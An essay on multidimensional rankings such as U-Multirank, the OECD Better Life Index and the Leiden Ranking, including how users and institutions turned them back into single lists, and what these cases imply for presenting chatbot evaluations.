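U-Multirank compared universities from 2014 until 2023, with initial funding of €2 million from the European Union. *Design and Testing the Feasibility of a Multidimensional Global University Ranking* (van Vught and Ziegele, 2011), by U-Multirank's designers, argues that users should choose the criteria themselves because there is no scientific theory of the best university and no body with the authority to define one. It contrasts universities with football leagues, which can have tables because everyone accepts the football authorities' rules.

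The site graded universities from A to E on about 30 indicators in five areas: teaching, research, knowledge transfer, international orientation and regional engagement. It had no composite score. Users could pick indicators and set a minimum level for each. A "sunburst" chart showed each university's profile, with longer rays for better results.

In February 2013 the League of European Research Universities, whose 21 members include Oxford and Cambridge, withdrew its support for U-Multirank. According to *Leru pulls out of EU’s U-Multirank scheme* (Grove, 2013), the league doubted that the data were reliable or comparable between countries, and objected to the work of collecting them. By 2015 U-Multirank covered 1,210 institutions, but only 672 had supplied their own data. Lomonosov Moscow State University came top for external research income partly because Harvard and Oxford were not in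 the comparison.

The site also struggled to get attention. De la Cour Communications, a firm whose founder covered the 2015 results as a journalist, reports that the British media largely ignored them, probably in part because no British university made any of the top-five lists. *The many measures of U-Multirank*, in the Australian newsletter Campus Morning Mail, praised the site as more careful than a single score but found it slow, and its writer failed to complete a comparison of computer science courses.

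People who did use it quickly rebuilt a single list. When the site launched in 2014, it itself offered a "medal table" that ordered universities by their grades on the chosen indicators (University Post, *New user-friendly tool to shake up the university rankings*). A year later, University College Cork counted its A grades, found that it had more than any other university, and called itself the top performing institution internationally. UCC (2015) reproduces messages congratulating it on being "voted" the best university in Europe, although there had been no vote.

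Counting As produces a composite score with weights that nobody chose, even though it looks neutral. Of the 28 grades Cork could receive, eight were for research and three, inferred by subtraction, were for teaching, so research counted almost three times as much as teaching. Bs counted for nothing. Universities that had not supplied data, such as Cambridge, could receive only 12 grades. Cambridge got ten As (83%) and Cork got 21 (75%), so ranking them by share of As instead of number would have reversed their order.

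U-Multirank's organisers encouraged lists too, perhaps because lists got them into the news. According to IYTE's library guide *U-Multirank*, they published "Top 25" lists with their fifth edition and announced that none of Harvard, MIT or Oxford was number one. Van Vught and Ziegele had planned some "authoritative" rankings of similar institutions from the start, alongside the personal ones.

U-Multirank ended in March 2023, according to its German partner CHE (2025). Its successor, the European Higher Education Sector Observatory (EHESO), promised universities "NO RANKINGS!" in its presentation *Introduction to the data collection process* (2025). A redesigned tool for comparing institutions opened in December 2025. EHESO's *Benchmarking Tool for Higher Education Institutions* describes an expert view and a simpler view, which uses a preset rule to select comparable universities for people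 who do not want to set up their own comparison. A tool for students, with sunburst charts, is due in full in autumn 2027.

### Why most people keep the default

The OECD's Better Life Index, which launched in 2011, has lasted longer. Users rate the importance of each topic, and the site reorders the countries by those ratings. In the current version, every topic starts at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, so the weights are equal until a user changes them.

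Journalists mostly reported the OECD list that weighted all topics equally. NPR's *Three Years In A Row, Australia Named Happiest Place By OECD* (2013) presented it as a happiness ranking, although life satisfaction was only one of the 11 topics. Martin (2013), in *How is Australia the best address on earth?*, gave Australia the "unofficial title" in the first sentence but then explained that, according to the OECD, no country was the absolute number one. Australia fell close to the bottom if work-life balance had the most weight.

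*What matters the most to people?* (Balestra, Boarini and Tosetto, 2018) reports more than eight million visits by December 2017 but only about 130,000 sets of weights shared with the OECD, or about one for every 60 visits. The share of people who tried their own weights may be much higher, since one person can visit many times and nobody has to share the result. Balestra and colleagues also warn that users may not realise that the ratings are relative. For example, someone who raises every topic from 3 to 5 gets the same list as before.

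Better evidence comes from the Leiden Ranking, which orders universities by their research publications. Its producers at Leiden University believe that no indicator is best and that visitors should pick their own, but the page has to open with some order. *Analyzing the activities of visitors of the Leiden Ranking website* (van Eck and Waltman, 2018) covers 92,029 visits to the 2017 edition. Visitors changed the order in 17.4% of the visits that included the list. They most often opened the profiles of Harvard, Toronto and Zhejiang, the first three universities in the default order. Some press reports treated that order as Leiden's recommendation.

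Van Eck and Waltman then tried two changes, for about a week each. When a prominent message told visitors to select their preferred indicator, 22.4% changed the order. When the page showed the same kind of message and opened in alphabetical order, 45.0% did. The changes ran one after the other, and visitors were not assigned to them at random, but the increase from 22.4% to 45.0% is too large to be chance. Still, more than half the visitors left the universities in alphabetical order. Those who did choose an indicator most often picked the number of publications, which was the old default.

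So readers rebuild a single list themselves, and they mostly accept one if the site supplies it. A ranker of chatbots who wants readers to choose their own weights should open with an alphabetical table and ask readers what matters to them before showing any ranking. Value Compass could make that change in an afternoon. Journalists will otherwise write their own headline, so the ranker should also offer them a true one, such as that none of the six chatbots did very well on both hatred and openness.

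Some benefits of ranking would remain. Developers would still know that someone was evaluating their models, and buyers would still not have to run thousands of test conversations themselves. Missing data would be less of a problem than for U-Multirank, since a ranker can usually test a chatbot without the developer's help. The pressure on developers would probably be weaker, though, because a developer whose model is "unranked against four others" has almost nothing to explain, without the embarrassment of coming last. Minimum standards keep more of the pressure because a model can visibly fail them.

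### Advertising the best dimension

Another objection is that profiles give every developer something to boast about. If a profile had ten unrelated dimensions and the top fifth of models on each got an A, about 89% of models would get at least one A by chance. Smith (2014) reports in *User-driven HE ranking, U-multirank, launches* that more than 95% of the institutions in U-Multirank had at least one A, while only 12% had more than ten.

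Universities used their grades to promote themselves. The University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt's Research, Knowledge Transfer Endeavors Receive "A" Grades* named the university's two strong areas in the headline. In Austria, JKU's *U-Multirank* (2022) explained that the system was not a league table but called the university a "national front-runner" on the same page. Cork's list of highlights covered four of the five areas and left out teaching.

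Developers can already cite only the results that favour them. xAI can cite The Future of Free Speech, which ranked Grok first, and Anthropic can cite the ADL, which ranked Claude first. These results are on separate organisations' websites, so a reader who sees one may never learn of the other. A profile at least puts the weak results on the same page as the strong ones, where a journalist or a competitor can easily find them.

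That only helps readers who look at the profile, and many will see only the advertisement. A ranker can make selective quotation harder by summarizing each model's best and worst results in one line, and by allowing developers to use the ranker's name and logo only with the whole line. Grok's summary would include both its acceptance of all 64 contested prompts and its ADL score, which was the lowest of the six.
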